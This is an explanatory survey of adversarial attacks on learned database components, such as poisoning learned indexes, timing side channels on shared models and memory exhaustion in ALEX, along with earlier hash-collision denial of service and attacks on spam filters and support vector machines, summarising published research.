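# Adversarial attacks on learned indexes, learned databases and other non-neural machine learning

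## Learned indexes and the other learned parts of a database

A learned index is a database index that uses a model fitted to the stored data, often just a straight line, to predict where a record is. It is one example of a learned component, a part of a system that fits a model to data or past workload, usually to run faster or use less memory. Learned indexes are the best studied of these, but researchers have proposed learned components for much of a database's internal work, from checking whether a key exists to choosing how to carry out a query.

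These models adapt to the data and queries they receive, and in a shared database some of those come from strangers. Someone who can add records or send queries may therefore be able to slow the database for everybody, exhaust its memory, or infer what other users have stored. Statistical spam filters, which learn from mail that outsiders write, had a similar problem years before learned indexes were proposed. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that most software that uses machine learning gives its predictions to the user, so a bad prediction is a bad output. A learned index uses its predictions internally, so a bad one affects only how long the user waits for the right record.

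### How a B-tree finds a key

A table may hold hundreds of millions of records. An index lets the database find one of them by its key, such as an account number or a timestamp, without reading the rest. If the keys are sorted, binary search already does this fairly well. It checks the middle key, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats, which takes about 27 comparisons for 100 million keys.

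The B-tree, the standard index in commercial databases, narrows the search more at each step because every node holds many dividing keys instead of one. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tree over 100 million records with 100 keys per node. The first node narrows the search to one million records, the second to 10,000, the third to 100, and the fourth to the record itself. A table a hundred times larger would need only one more level, and this slow growth is called logarithmic time.

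The bound still holds after insertions because of how the tree grows. A new key goes into a node at the bottom level, called a leaf. If the leaf is full, the tree splits it in two and passes a dividing key up to the parent, which may have to split in turn. The tree gets taller only when the root splits, so every leaf stays at the same depth, and splits leave nodes at least roughly half full. The tree only compares keys to find which is larger and never does arithmetic on them, so keys inserted in the same relative order produce the same tree shape whether they are evenly spaced or clustered. A hostile user can make a B-tree bigger by adding keys but cannot make it disproportionately deep. This is a worst-case guarantee, meaning a proven limit on time or memory that holds for every input.

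Because a B-tree works the same way however its keys are distributed, it cannot take advantage of regular data. For example, if the keys are consecutive integers starting at *a*, the position of key *k*, counting from zero, is *k* − *a*, so a single subtraction could replace the search through the tree.

### Predicting a position and correcting the error

Kraska and colleagues generalised that observation. They started from the idea that a B-tree is already a model of the data, because it takes a key and returns a region of the sorted array where the key must be. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) similarly treats a B-tree that stores every *n*th key as an approximate index whose answer can be off by at most *n* − 1 positions. If an approximate answer is good enough for a B-tree, some other model could supply it.

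A learned index approximates each key's rank, which is its position in sorted order. The function that maps each key to its rank is the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. Statisticians usually divide the rank by the number of keys so that the CDF runs from 0 to 1, but here it stays unnormalised, as it does in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020). With keys on the horizontal axis and ranks on the vertical one, the CDF is a rising staircase, and fitting a learned index means finding a simple curve close to it.

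Take the four keys 2, 6, 7 and 12, with ranks 1 to 4. The least-squares line, the one with the smallest total squared error, is approximately

rank ≈ 0.305 × key + 0.438.

| Key | True rank | Predicted rank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.05 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.27 | +0.27 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.58 | −0.42 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.10 | +0.10 |

An array has no position 2.58, so the index has to round. If it rounds down, three of the four predictions are exactly right and key 7 comes out at position 2. The database looks there, finds 6, sees that 6 is too small, moves one place to the right and finds 7. A search for 9, which nobody stored, works just as well: the line gives 3.19, position 3 holds 7, position 4 holds 12, and since the array is sorted there is nowhere else 9 could be. Even a hopeless model that predicted position 1 for every key would lead to correct answers, after a longer walk. (A fifth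 key placed among the four would raise the rank of every larger key and so bend the line, which is the opening for the poisoning attacks on these models.)

Real indexes correct prediction errors with faster methods than walking one position at a time. One method, which Kraska and colleagues used in their experiments, runs the model on every stored key in advance, records the worst over- and under-prediction, and limits a binary search to the range between them. Another is exponential search, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and more positions away, doubling the distance until it passes the target, then does a binary search in the last gap. It takes about 20 comparisons to correct an error of 1,000 positions. So when an attacker multiplies the prediction error by a hundred, lookup time rises by much less, although each distant probe may miss the processor's cache, which adds another 50 to 100 cycles.

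A bad model normally slows a learned index without making its answers wrong, but a range query that starts at a key missing from the array can be an exception. The index measures its stored error window only on keys that are in the array at the time. If the model's predictions do not always rise with the key, the window for an absent key can miss the position where that key would belong, and the range query then starts in the wrong place. Kraska and colleagues suggest forcing the model to be monotonic, widening the window whenever the search ends at its edge, or using exponential search, which needs no window. With any of these precautions, the index returns correct answers whatever the model predicts.

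A learned index can beat a B-tree only if arithmetic is fast enough. Kraska and colleagues estimate that searching one B-tree node takes about 50 processor cycles, in which a modern processor could do some 400 arithmetic operations, so a model wins if it can narrow the search a hundredfold with fewer operations than that. They first trained a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons on the timestamps of 200 million web-server log entries. Each prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds, against 300 for a B-tree traversal. Much of that time was overhead from TensorFlow, a library designed for far larger models. The shape of the data also limited accuracy. A CDF looks smooth at a large scale, so one small model can get within thousands of positions of the target, but the CDF is irregular at a small scale, which makes it hard for a single model to narrow the search further.

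### RMI, the PGM-index and ALEX

Kraska and colleagues designed the recursive model index, or RMI, to handle that last stretch. A top model roughly predicts a key's position, and the index uses the prediction to pick one of many small models, each covering part of the key range. With 200 million records and 10,000 small models, a rough prediction of position 50 million selects model number 2,500, which then predicts the final position. There is no search between the stages. The top model can be a small neural network or a regression. The lower ones are normally straight lines, because lines take little computation and a few thousand keys at a time are often close to linear. On a dataset of map longitudes, an RMI with 10,000 lower models took 98 nanoseconds per lookup and 0.15 megabytes, against 265 nanoseconds and 13 megabytes for the best B-tree. The gain was smaller on the web logs, which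 are much harder to fit because they follow class schedules and holidays. There the same configuration took 222 nanoseconds against 260. These results are for read-only use. The basic RMI also has no worst-case guarantee, so *The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019) leaves it out of its table of proven bounds. Kraska and colleagues did describe a hybrid that replaces any lower model with too large an error with a B-tree, but they reported no results for it on these integer datasets because it brought no significant benefit there.

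The PGM-index fixes the largest permitted error, ε, and then looks for the fewest line segments that stay within it. Ferragina and Vinciguerra (2020) build the segments in one pass over the sorted keys, starting a new segment whenever the next key would leave no line within ε of all the current segment's points. They then take the first key of each segment, fit segments to those keys, and repeat until one segment is left at the top. A lookup starts there and searches only about 2ε entries at each level below. In their worked example, with ε = 1, a search for key 76 ends with a predicted position of 17, and the key is at 18. The structure contains no neural networks. A flat line through the middle of any 2ε consecutive ranks is within ε of all of them, so each segment covers at least about 2ε keys, and *n* keys never need more than roughly *n*/(2ε) segments. With ε = 64, a million keys need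 at most about 7,800 segments, and regular data needs far fewer. Researchers disagree about whether the construction finds the minimum number of segments. Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees*, say the claim that it does is wrong and prove instead that the number is at most 3/2 of the minimum, while Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, still describe the construction as optimal. The error limit ε holds in either case. To handle insertions, the index keeps several sorted arrays of doubling size, each with its own segments, and merges them as they fill. Sato and colleagues report that database systems and search engines have begun to adopt the PGM-index.

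*ALEX* (Ding, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) presents a learned index of the same name, designed for data that changes all the time. To insert a key into a packed array, a database has to shift every larger key along by one place. ALEX is a tree that keeps gaps between the keys in its leaves, so a new key usually goes into a gap or needs only a short shift. If the sort order allows, ALEX puts each key where the leaf's model predicts it, so that later lookups find it there. All its models are straight lines. Those in the upper nodes compute exactly which child to visit, and an exponential search in the leaf corrects any error in the leaf model's prediction. By default a leaf may become 80 percent full before ALEX enlarges or splits it, by rules that matter a great deal to an attacker. On mixtures of reads and writes, Ding and colleagues measured up to 4.1 times the performance of a B+-tree (the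 common B-tree variant that keeps all records at the leaves), with an index up to 2,000 times smaller. However, their keys were random samples from real and synthetic datasets. As Schuster and colleagues observe, nobody had tested ALEX on keys chosen to hurt it, and its insertions can take far more work than its lookups.

### Bloom filters, estimators, optimizers and advisors

A Bloom filter is a compact test for whether a key is in a set, which a database can run before it reads from slow storage. The filter is an array of bits. Several hash functions, which scatter keys over positions in an apparently random way, map each stored key to a few positions, and the filter sets those bits to 1. A queried key is certainly absent if any of its bits is 0 and probably present if they are all 1, with a small rate of false positives.

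A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter. If the classifier scores a key above a threshold, the key is reported as present. Otherwise the query goes to the ordinary filter, which holds the stored keys that the classifier misses, so there are still no false negatives. Kraska and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million phishing addresses, using a recurrent neural network that read each address one character at a time. The network missed 55 percent of the stored addresses, but it was so small that the network and backup filter together took 1.31 megabytes, compared with 2.04 for an ordinary filter alone, at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. That rate was measured on sample queries, so it holds for later queries only if they resemble the sample, and an attacker's queries may not.

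A cardinality estimator predicts how many rows a query or one of its steps will return. Traditional estimators use stored summaries such as histograms, while learned ones range from decision-tree models to neural networks.

The query optimizer uses those predictions to choose an execution plan, which specifies which tables to join first and by which method. A plan that is good for ten rows can be terrible for ten million. Bao, a learned optimizer that Schuster and colleagues attack, runs the PostgreSQL database's own optimizer under several different settings to generate plans, then uses a neural network trained on past running times to choose one.

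An index advisor works on a slower timescale. It examines a workload and recommends which columns to index, since each index speeds up some queries but takes space and slows down writes. Learned advisors improve their recommendations by trial and error, using either linear models or neural networks.

A wrong prediction by the optimizer, the advisor or the learned index slows a query down but doesn't change its answer. Whether the model is a neural network matters little for most of what follows, because a straight line in an index and a network in an optimizer are open to attack for the same reason. Both are fitted to what users supply.

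### The kinds of attack

Poisoning means adding to or changing the data a model is fitted to so that the model performs worse for others. In an index, the poison consists of ordinary, valid keys. These could come, for example, from patients who contribute their own records to a medical database, or from users of a security service that lets anyone submit signs of an intrusion, according to Kornaropoulos and colleagues. The usual measure of the attacker's effort is the poisoning percentage, the number of poison keys per hundred legitimate ones.

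An adversarial input is a request crafted to make an already fitted model err, without changing the model. For example, an attacker might find a web address that is not in the set but that a learned Bloom filter's classifier scores as if it were. One such request does little harm, but many can keep a shared system busy with useless work.

In a timing attack, the attacker sends requests, measures how long each takes, and infers something hidden, such as whether somebody else recently ran a certain query. Schuster and colleagues see a precedent in processor hardware. Caches and branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next) also adapt to recent use by everyone who shares the machine, and researchers have mounted many timing attacks on them.

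An algorithmic complexity attack uses valid inputs chosen to drive an algorithm to its worst-case time or memory use. The term describes how the attack causes damage, so the same attack can also count as poisoning. For example, Schuster and colleagues classify the insertions that exhaust ALEX's memory as poisoning, while *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (2024) uses the other term in its title. Algorithmic complexity attacks long predate learned indexes.

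### Colliding keys in hash tables

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach named algorithmic complexity attacks in 2003, in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. Their main target was the hash table, which stores each key in a slot that a hash function computes from the key. If the keys spread evenly over the slots, finding a key stays fast and takes about the same time however many keys the table holds. A typical table puts keys that land in the same slot in a list, which it then has to search. Programmers accepted this because long lists are very unlikely with ordinary keys.

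Hash collisions are easy to produce on purpose if the hash function is public and fixed. An attacker computes in advance a large set of keys that all land in one slot, then sends them. Each new key is compared with all the earlier ones, so 10,000 colliding keys take about 50 million comparisons, while 10,000 well-spread keys would take about 10,000. Crosby and Wallach tried this on Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. They sent well-formed packets at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, so there was no flood or malformed packet for a filter to catch. After six minutes, a dedicated Bro server was using all of its processor time and dropping as much as 71 percent of its traffic.

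In December 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin, that the same attack still worked against much of the web. PHP, Java, Python, Ruby and Microsoft's ASP.NET all had hash functions predictable enough to attack, and web software on these platforms commonly places the field names of a submitted form in a hash table before the site's own code handles them. One form with many colliding field names could occupy a processor for minutes. The attack became known as HashDoS, and Microsoft issued an emergency patch within days. Perl, another language common on web servers, was better protected because its developers had made its hash function unpredictable after the 2003 paper.

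## Who attacks a learned component, and what they can see and change

The HashDoS attackers needed little knowledge or access, because the hash functions were public and anyone could submit a form. An attack on a learned component usually requires more, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, and the attacker may not be able to see that data. Researchers have made different assumptions about how much the attacker can see, and an attack that succeeds with full knowledge of a table is weak evidence of what someone without that knowledge could do.

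*Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a general framework for working out who can do what. It is the journal version of their 2022 paper *Learned Systems Security*, which called adversarial machine learning a universal threat to learned systems. The journal version limits that claim to learned components in database systems. It also warns that the learned and conventional versions of a system often differ only subtly in how open they are to attack. Conventional databases have weaknesses too, so what matters is how much the model adds to them. For example, an attacker can flood a hash table with collisions, and a histogram already summarises everybody's rows.

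### Two root causes

Schuster and colleagues trace the added risk to two causes, one of which is that a model creates new information flows. One user's data then affects what another user experiences in ways that the conventional component did not allow.

The four-key index from the previous section shows this. Suppose one user owns keys 2, 6 and 7, and another owns 12. The model predicts position 2.58 for key 7, which rounds down to 2, so the search starts one place too early. If the second user had stored 8 instead of 12, the model would have predicted 3.07, and the search would have started in the right place. A B-tree would have the same shape in both cases because the order of the keys doesn't change, but in the learned index, the time it takes to find the first user's key depends on the value of the second user's key.

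A single step is far too quick to time, but the errors in a large index can be much bigger, and the owner of 7 may learn something about the fourth key by timing lookups. Poisoning exploits the same dependence, because the owner of the fourth key can choose its value to make lookups of 7 slower.

The other root cause is weaker worst-case behaviour. Designers adopt a model because it does well on typical data, but an attacker can supply atypical data. Some learned components, like the basic RMI, have no worst-case guarantee. The PGM-index has one, but Sato and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it robust to poisoning. People choose a PGM-index because it normally does far better than its guarantee. If a few malicious keys can push its performance down towards the guaranteed level, the administrator loses the benefit that justified the choice, even though the guarantee still holds. A B+-tree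 is less exposed to this problem because its size grows in proportion to the number of keys, so an administrator can predict how much larger another 10 percent of keys will make it.

### From a weak model to an attack on the database

Under the framework, the analyst first finds the learned parts of the system, then considers known attacks on those kinds of models, and finally tries to turn each one into an attack on the whole system, using only what a real attacker could send and observe.

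A learned Bloom filter uses a classifier to help decide whether a database needs to check slow storage for a key. An attacker with direct access to the classifier could search for absent keys that score above the threshold. A real user never sees the score, but each false positive causes an unnecessary storage read, which delays the reply. By timing replies, the user may be able to find such keys through the database alone.

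Many attacks lose their force at the third step, but some systems amplify the model's error, so the size of that error is a poor guide to the damage. An attack that ruins an index's model, for example, may add only a few comparisons to each lookup. But if a cardinality estimator is wrong about one step of a query, the optimizer may choose a plan that takes hours.

Asking the same questions about the components described earlier gives the following picture.

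| Component | What users contribute to the model | What a user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned index | Stored keys | Time to find a key |
| Learned Bloom filter | Stored keys, sometimes past queries | Whether a request for an absent key is slow |
| Cardinality estimator | Rows, sometimes past queries | Running time, through the chosen plan |
| Learned optimizer | Past queries and their running times | Running time |
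| Index advisor | Past queries | Which queries speed up or slow down after a change of indexes |

Schuster and colleagues surveyed nine classes of system in this way and concluded that the threat is universal among learned database components, though their evidence is uneven. They built and tested three exploits: one recovered traces of past queries from the Bao optimizer, one exhausted the memory of ALEX, and one let users of a shared PGM-index learn about each other's keys. The rest of the survey relies on analysis, which can show that an attack path exists but not how much damage an attack would do.

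In this analysis, shared components are more vulnerable than unshared ones. If a cloud provider fits a separate model to each customer's data, a malicious customer can slow down only their own queries and learn only what they already know. If all customers share one model, each of them changes it and is affected by it. A shared model takes less memory than separate ones and has more examples to learn from. But Schuster and colleagues regard some leakage as inherent in any learned component that several parties share, because a model that adapts to everyone's data has to behave differently when that data changes.

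### Users and outsiders

The attacker in most of this research is a concurrent user, someone with a legitimate account on the same system as the victim. That account lets the attacker run queries, time them and usually insert records. The attacker can also repeat a measurement thousands of times to average out the noise, and watch how the system responds to each insertion.

An outsider has no account but may still tamper with data on its way into the database, or observe a side channel, such as how long a reply takes to arrive over the network. Tampering can be easy. Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out that people contribute data indirectly through their actions, and that the real datasets in the original learned-index experiments came from many contributors. One of those datasets was a web-server log keyed by request time, so anyone could have added a key by visiting the site.

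They could not have chosen any key they liked, though, because the server's clock sets the timestamp. To add a poison key for three in the morning, an attacker would have had to send a request at that time, and could not have added one to last year's records. An attacker who can type an arbitrary number into a field has much more freedom. Two systems with the same index can therefore be very unequally exposed, depending on where their keys come from.

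Attackers also differ in what they want. Kornaropoulos and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which aim to cause errors on particular records, from availability attacks, which make the model worse for everybody. They study availability attacks, and suggest that the attacker might be a competitor or someone attempting denial of service. Timing attackers instead want to spy on the database without being noticed, so they gain nothing by slowing it down.

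### Why the usual threat models fit badly

Much of the research on attacking machine learning concerns models that the attacker can query directly. Someone attacking an image classifier submits a picture and gets back a label, perhaps with a confidence score, then changes the picture slightly and tries again. Attackers can rarely do this with a learned component. Schuster and colleagues write that attackers face "a level of indirection" because they cannot interact with the model itself.

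An attacker cannot see a learned index's output. The index's errors show only in the response time, which also depends on the network, the processor's cache and what other users are doing.

The attacker also controls the model's input only indirectly. Bao's neural network receives PostgreSQL's execution plans, not the text of the query, so an attacker who wants to give the network a particular plan has to find a query for which PostgreSQL would produce it.

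The attacker also can't set the labels, the right answers from which a model learns. Kornaropoulos and colleagues found that this ruled out every earlier poisoning attack on regression, because those attacks chose both the horizontal and the vertical position of a false point on the graph. In an index, the vertical position is the key's rank, which is determined by sorting. An attacker who adds key 9 to the keys 2, 6, 7 and 12 can't give it any rank but 4. Attackers face a similar restriction with a learned optimizer, which learns from running times that the database measures. They can submit slow queries but can't report false times.

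This restriction gives the attacker less choice about each false point, but each point changes more of the data. In ordinary regression, a false point leaves the honest points where they were, whereas adding key 9 to the index also pushes key 12 from rank 4 to rank 5. In a table of a million keys, one small poison key would change the rank of almost every other key.

Indirection makes attacks harder to design, but not necessarily weak. Schuster and colleagues built three exploits, and all of them worked despite it. They suggest that indirection has mainly obscured the risk, since a developer who sees no way for users to reach the model may conclude that users cannot affect it.

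### What the published attacks assume

The main attacks on indexes and optimizers differ in almost every respect that matters to a defender.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Access and timing | Goal | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning an RMI (Kornaropoulos and colleagues) | All legitimate keys and the model's parameters | Adds keys before training, up to a poisoning percentage of 20 | Slow lookups for everybody | Mean squared error; distance from predicted to true position |
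| Poisoning a PGM-index (Sato and colleagues) | All legitimate keys and the error limit ε | Adds keys before the index is built | A larger index | Number of segments; index size |
| Insertions into ALEX (Schuster and colleagues; *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*) | ALEX's design and, for some attacks, the stored keys or an estimate of them | Adds keys to a running index | Exhausted memory or slow operations | Memory use; running time |
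| Timing a shared PGM-index (Schuster and colleagues) | The attacker's own keys | Looks up those keys in a running index | The distribution of other users' keys | Query time and what it reveals |
| Timing Bao (Schuster and colleagues) | The attacker's own queries | Sends queries to a running database | Other users' past queries | Running time and what it reveals |

The last column makes the headline numbers hard to compare. Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not measure lookup time, because the optimised code behind the original RMI results was not public. They measured mean squared error instead, and found that poisoning could increase it a hundredfold for a single linear model. Because this measure squares each error, the typical prediction is then about ten times further from the target, so they estimate that the system may have to access up to ten times as many memory locations. That estimate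 assumes that search time grows in proportion to the distance, but an exponential search needs only about seven more comparisons to correct an error ten times as large.

Sato and colleagues increased the number of segments in a PGM-index by up to 120 times by adding 10 percent more keys. This does harm much more directly, because the memory an index needs is roughly proportional to its number of segments, and the whole index also grew by up to 120 times. An administrator would notice the extra memory before the slower lookups, because lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of segments. Having 120 times as many segments adds about seven steps to a binary search, plus the time taken by extra cache misses.

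Percentages can also make an attack sound easier than it is. Ten percent of a 200-million-key table is 20 million insertions. A large contributor to a shared dataset might add that many keys unnoticed, but an ordinary customer would probably hit a quota or be billed for the insertions.

The two poisoning attacks also require difficult timing, because the attacker has to know all the legitimate keys and still insert the poison before anyone builds the index. If the index is built only once, the attacker has to be the last person to contribute. The assumption is more plausible when the database rebuilds its index at regular intervals, since the attacker can study the current data and poison the next model. Attacks on ALEX avoid the problem because ALEX adjusts its models as keys arrive.

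### Does the attacker really know the data?

Both poisoning attacks are white-box, which is the assumption critics are most likely to reject. Kornaropoulos and colleagues defend it by noting that most academic work on learned indexes uses public datasets. Anyone with the keys can build the same index and read the model's parameters.

This is convincing for tables that really are public, such as map locations or published salary records, but not for private ones. Researchers use public datasets so that others can repeat their experiments, which is not evidence that an attacker could get a hospital's patient numbers or a bank's transactions.

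For private tables, Kornaropoulos and colleagues suggest that the attacker could build a substitute dataset from general knowledge of how the keys are distributed, compute poison keys for it and insert them into the real index. They cite earlier work showing that poisoning often transfers between models, but do not study black-box attacks on indexes. Sato and colleagues suggest a similar approach and add that an attacker might also estimate ε from limited observations.

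How well a substitute works should depend on how precisely the attack has to place its keys. Sato and colleagues prove that, to maximise a single line's largest error, an attacker can always do best with poison keys that sit right next to legitimate ones, or in an unbroken run that starts next to one. Somebody who knows only the general shape of the distribution can't place keys that precisely. But a less effective attack may still do a lot of harm, and some private keys are easy to guess. Account numbers, for example, often run in sequence, so a user who opens two accounts a week apart can estimate how many others opened one in between.

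An attacker might get around this problem with a timing attack. If users of a shared index can learn about each other's keys by timing their own lookups, an attacker could use those timings to make the estimate that a poisoning attack needs. The two attacks together would then be more dangerous than either alone, although each stage would add errors.

The white-box assumption is still a sensible starting point for a designer. Sato and colleagues justify it on the grounds that it lets a designer measure how sensitive the index is without relying on secrets that might leak. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular private database, because the results show what a well-informed attacker could do but not how many such attackers there are.

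### Where learned components are in use

The clearest evidence of production use comes from Microsoft and concerns query optimizers rather than indexes. *Steering Query Optimizers* describes how researchers adapted Bao's approach to SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for processing very large datasets. They built a pipeline to find better optimizer settings for recurring jobs. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* describes the system that followed, QO-Advisor, and reports results on production workloads.

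Schuster and colleagues attacked Bao, but Microsoft deployed a different optimizer, QO-Advisor, which moves the search for better plans into what its designers call "a massive offline pipeline". One of their stated aims was to avoid unexpected slowdowns in production. An attacker who wanted to influence QO-Advisor or learn from it would have to work through that pipeline, so the timing results for Bao do not apply to it directly. SCOPE's users also work for the same company. They may have data to hide from one another, but they are not mutually distrustful strangers, as users of a public cloud service are.

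Amazon has added machine learning to the workload manager of Redshift, its commercial cloud data warehouse. The workload manager decides how many queries to run at once and when to add machines. None of the attacks in the table targets this learned component.

There is less evidence for learned indexes. Google researchers reported in 2020 that they had integrated one into Bigtable, the company's distributed disk-based database, and that reads became faster, but this does not establish that customers' data now depends on it. Sato and colleagues mention adopters of the PGM-index, and the open-source search engine Manticore is probably one of them. Whether strangers can insert keys into the same index would depend on how each operator has set it up.

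No known public report describes an attack on a learned index or other learned database component outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence of safety, because attackers have had few confirmed deployments to target. An administrator who found a database running slowly or short of memory would also have many more familiar explanations to check first, and a successful timing attack might leave no evidence except a large number of ordinary queries.

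## Attacks on spam filters, linear models and decision trees

Statistical spam filters, unlike learned indexes, had real attackers before researchers studied the problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got past early filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Researchers reported a similar weakness in deep neural networks nine years later. The early targets were simple models whose predictions were used directly, so an attacker succeeded as soon as the filter labeled a spam message as legitimate.

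### Getting spam past a linear filter

Many filters of the time used naive Bayes, a model that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. The weight is the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, so words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Here are four invented examples:

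| Word | How common it is | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 12 times as common in spam | +2.5 |
| cheap | 4.5 times as common in spam | +1.5 |
| meeting | 3.3 times as common in legitimate mail | −1.2 |
| attached | 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail | −0.8 |

Suppose the threshold is 2.5. A message containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 4.0, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.8, still too high, but adding "attached" as well lowers it to 2.0, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Because the weights add up, enough innocent words can outweigh any suspicious one.

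Dalvi and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem, in which each change to a message carries a penalty and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. If every added word carries the same penalty, the spammer first adds the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail. They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

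Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter designed to counter the attack. For each incoming message, it computes which spam messages an optimal spammer would have changed into this one, and adds their probabilities to the evidence for blocking it. This filter missed only 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. However, the result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer uses exactly the strategy the filter was designed for. When they simulated repeated rounds of the contest, the two sides never settled into fixed strategies. Words that spammers had added stopped being signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them, and then the same words became useful again.

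### Guessing the weights, or testing for them

A real spammer doesn't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how effective guessing would be against two filters trained on about half a million Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes, and the other used logistic regression, which also gives each word a weight but chooses all the weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail.

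Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam to the filters, because spammers were already padding their messages with such words. Words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam were much better at getting messages through. With the best word list for each filter, adding about 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and about 149 would get half past logistic regression. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30 words for either filter.

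To run such tests, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and another that it accepts, then changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time. At some point the filter blocks the changed message, and the attacker has two messages that differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker can then add other words to the barely blocked message and see which ones make the filter accept it.

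Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that it can be computationally intractable to find out whether a particular word ever affects a spam filter's verdict, but the attacker doesn't need to know this. The paper gives an algorithm that repeatedly undoes changes to the message, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. It always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and in their experiments it never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum.

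With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 23 words and took about 261,000 test messages, while the median attack on logistic regression changed 10 words and took 119,000. Lists of 1,000 words reduced the median to between 9,000 and 25,000 messages, which is still conspicuous if they all go to one test account. The same work shows that a more accurate filter can be less robust. Logistic regression missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but it gave some features very large negative weights. One of these features alone supplied 63 percent of the change in score that a typical blocked message needed to get through.

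Early results from Lowd and Meek suggested that frequent retraining makes added words less effective. But a filter that retrains on incoming mail also lets senders influence its weights.

### Poisoning a spam filter

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate messages, either to make users switch it off or to stop them from reading a particular message, such as a competitor's bid.

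The attack needs no false labels. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the organisation correctly labels it as spam. When the filter retrains, it treats those words as evidence of spam and starts filtering out legitimate messages that contain them.

SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. (It also adjusts the scores of rarely seen words, which this example ignores.) Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a technical term appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 0.05, strong evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the term, the score rises to 0.83. A common word that started with the same score, from 2,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam ones, would rise only to 0.09.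 The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, and a dictionary contains many of them.

Nelson and colleagues put 90,000 words from Usenet discussions into each attack message. When these messages made up 1 percent of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. A longer word list from a standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real messages. The percentage of attack messages understates the effort involved, because each message was so long. At 2 percent, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

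An attacker with a particular message in mind can send much shorter ones. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and assumed that the attacker could guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30 percent of the words was enough to change the verdict on 60 percent of the targets. (They give 300 messages as 16 percent of the training mail, but it is 6 percent of 5,000.)

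They also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which trains small filters with and without a suspect message and compares their mistakes on other mail. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by an average of at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every dictionary attack message and no others. RONI could not detect the targeted attacks, because they affect how the filter classifies a message that has not arrived yet. A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the poisoned scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure".

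### Poisoning as a two-level problem

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding a word to an attack message never reduces the harm done by another. The attacker's best strategy is simply to include as many words as possible. In most models, though, the parameters depend on one another, so the attacker has to predict how the whole model will change.

Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another. If *D* is the legitimate training data, *P* the poison and θ the model's parameters, the attacker solves

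maximise over *P*: harm(θ\*), where θ\* = the θ that minimises training loss on *D* ∪ *P*.

In the inner problem, the victim trains a model as usual, but on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison to make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on clean data. Trying every possible set of poison is infeasible because the attacker would have to retrain the model for each one.

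*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives an efficient way to choose poison points for a widely used classifier. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. The boundary's position depends only on the training points that are on or inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. If a poison point moves slightly without changing which points are on the margin, which are outside it on the correct side, and which are inside it or misclassified, the boundary moves smoothly and the attacker can calculate how. The attacker moves the point a short way in whichever direction raises the error fastest, updates the model and repeats.

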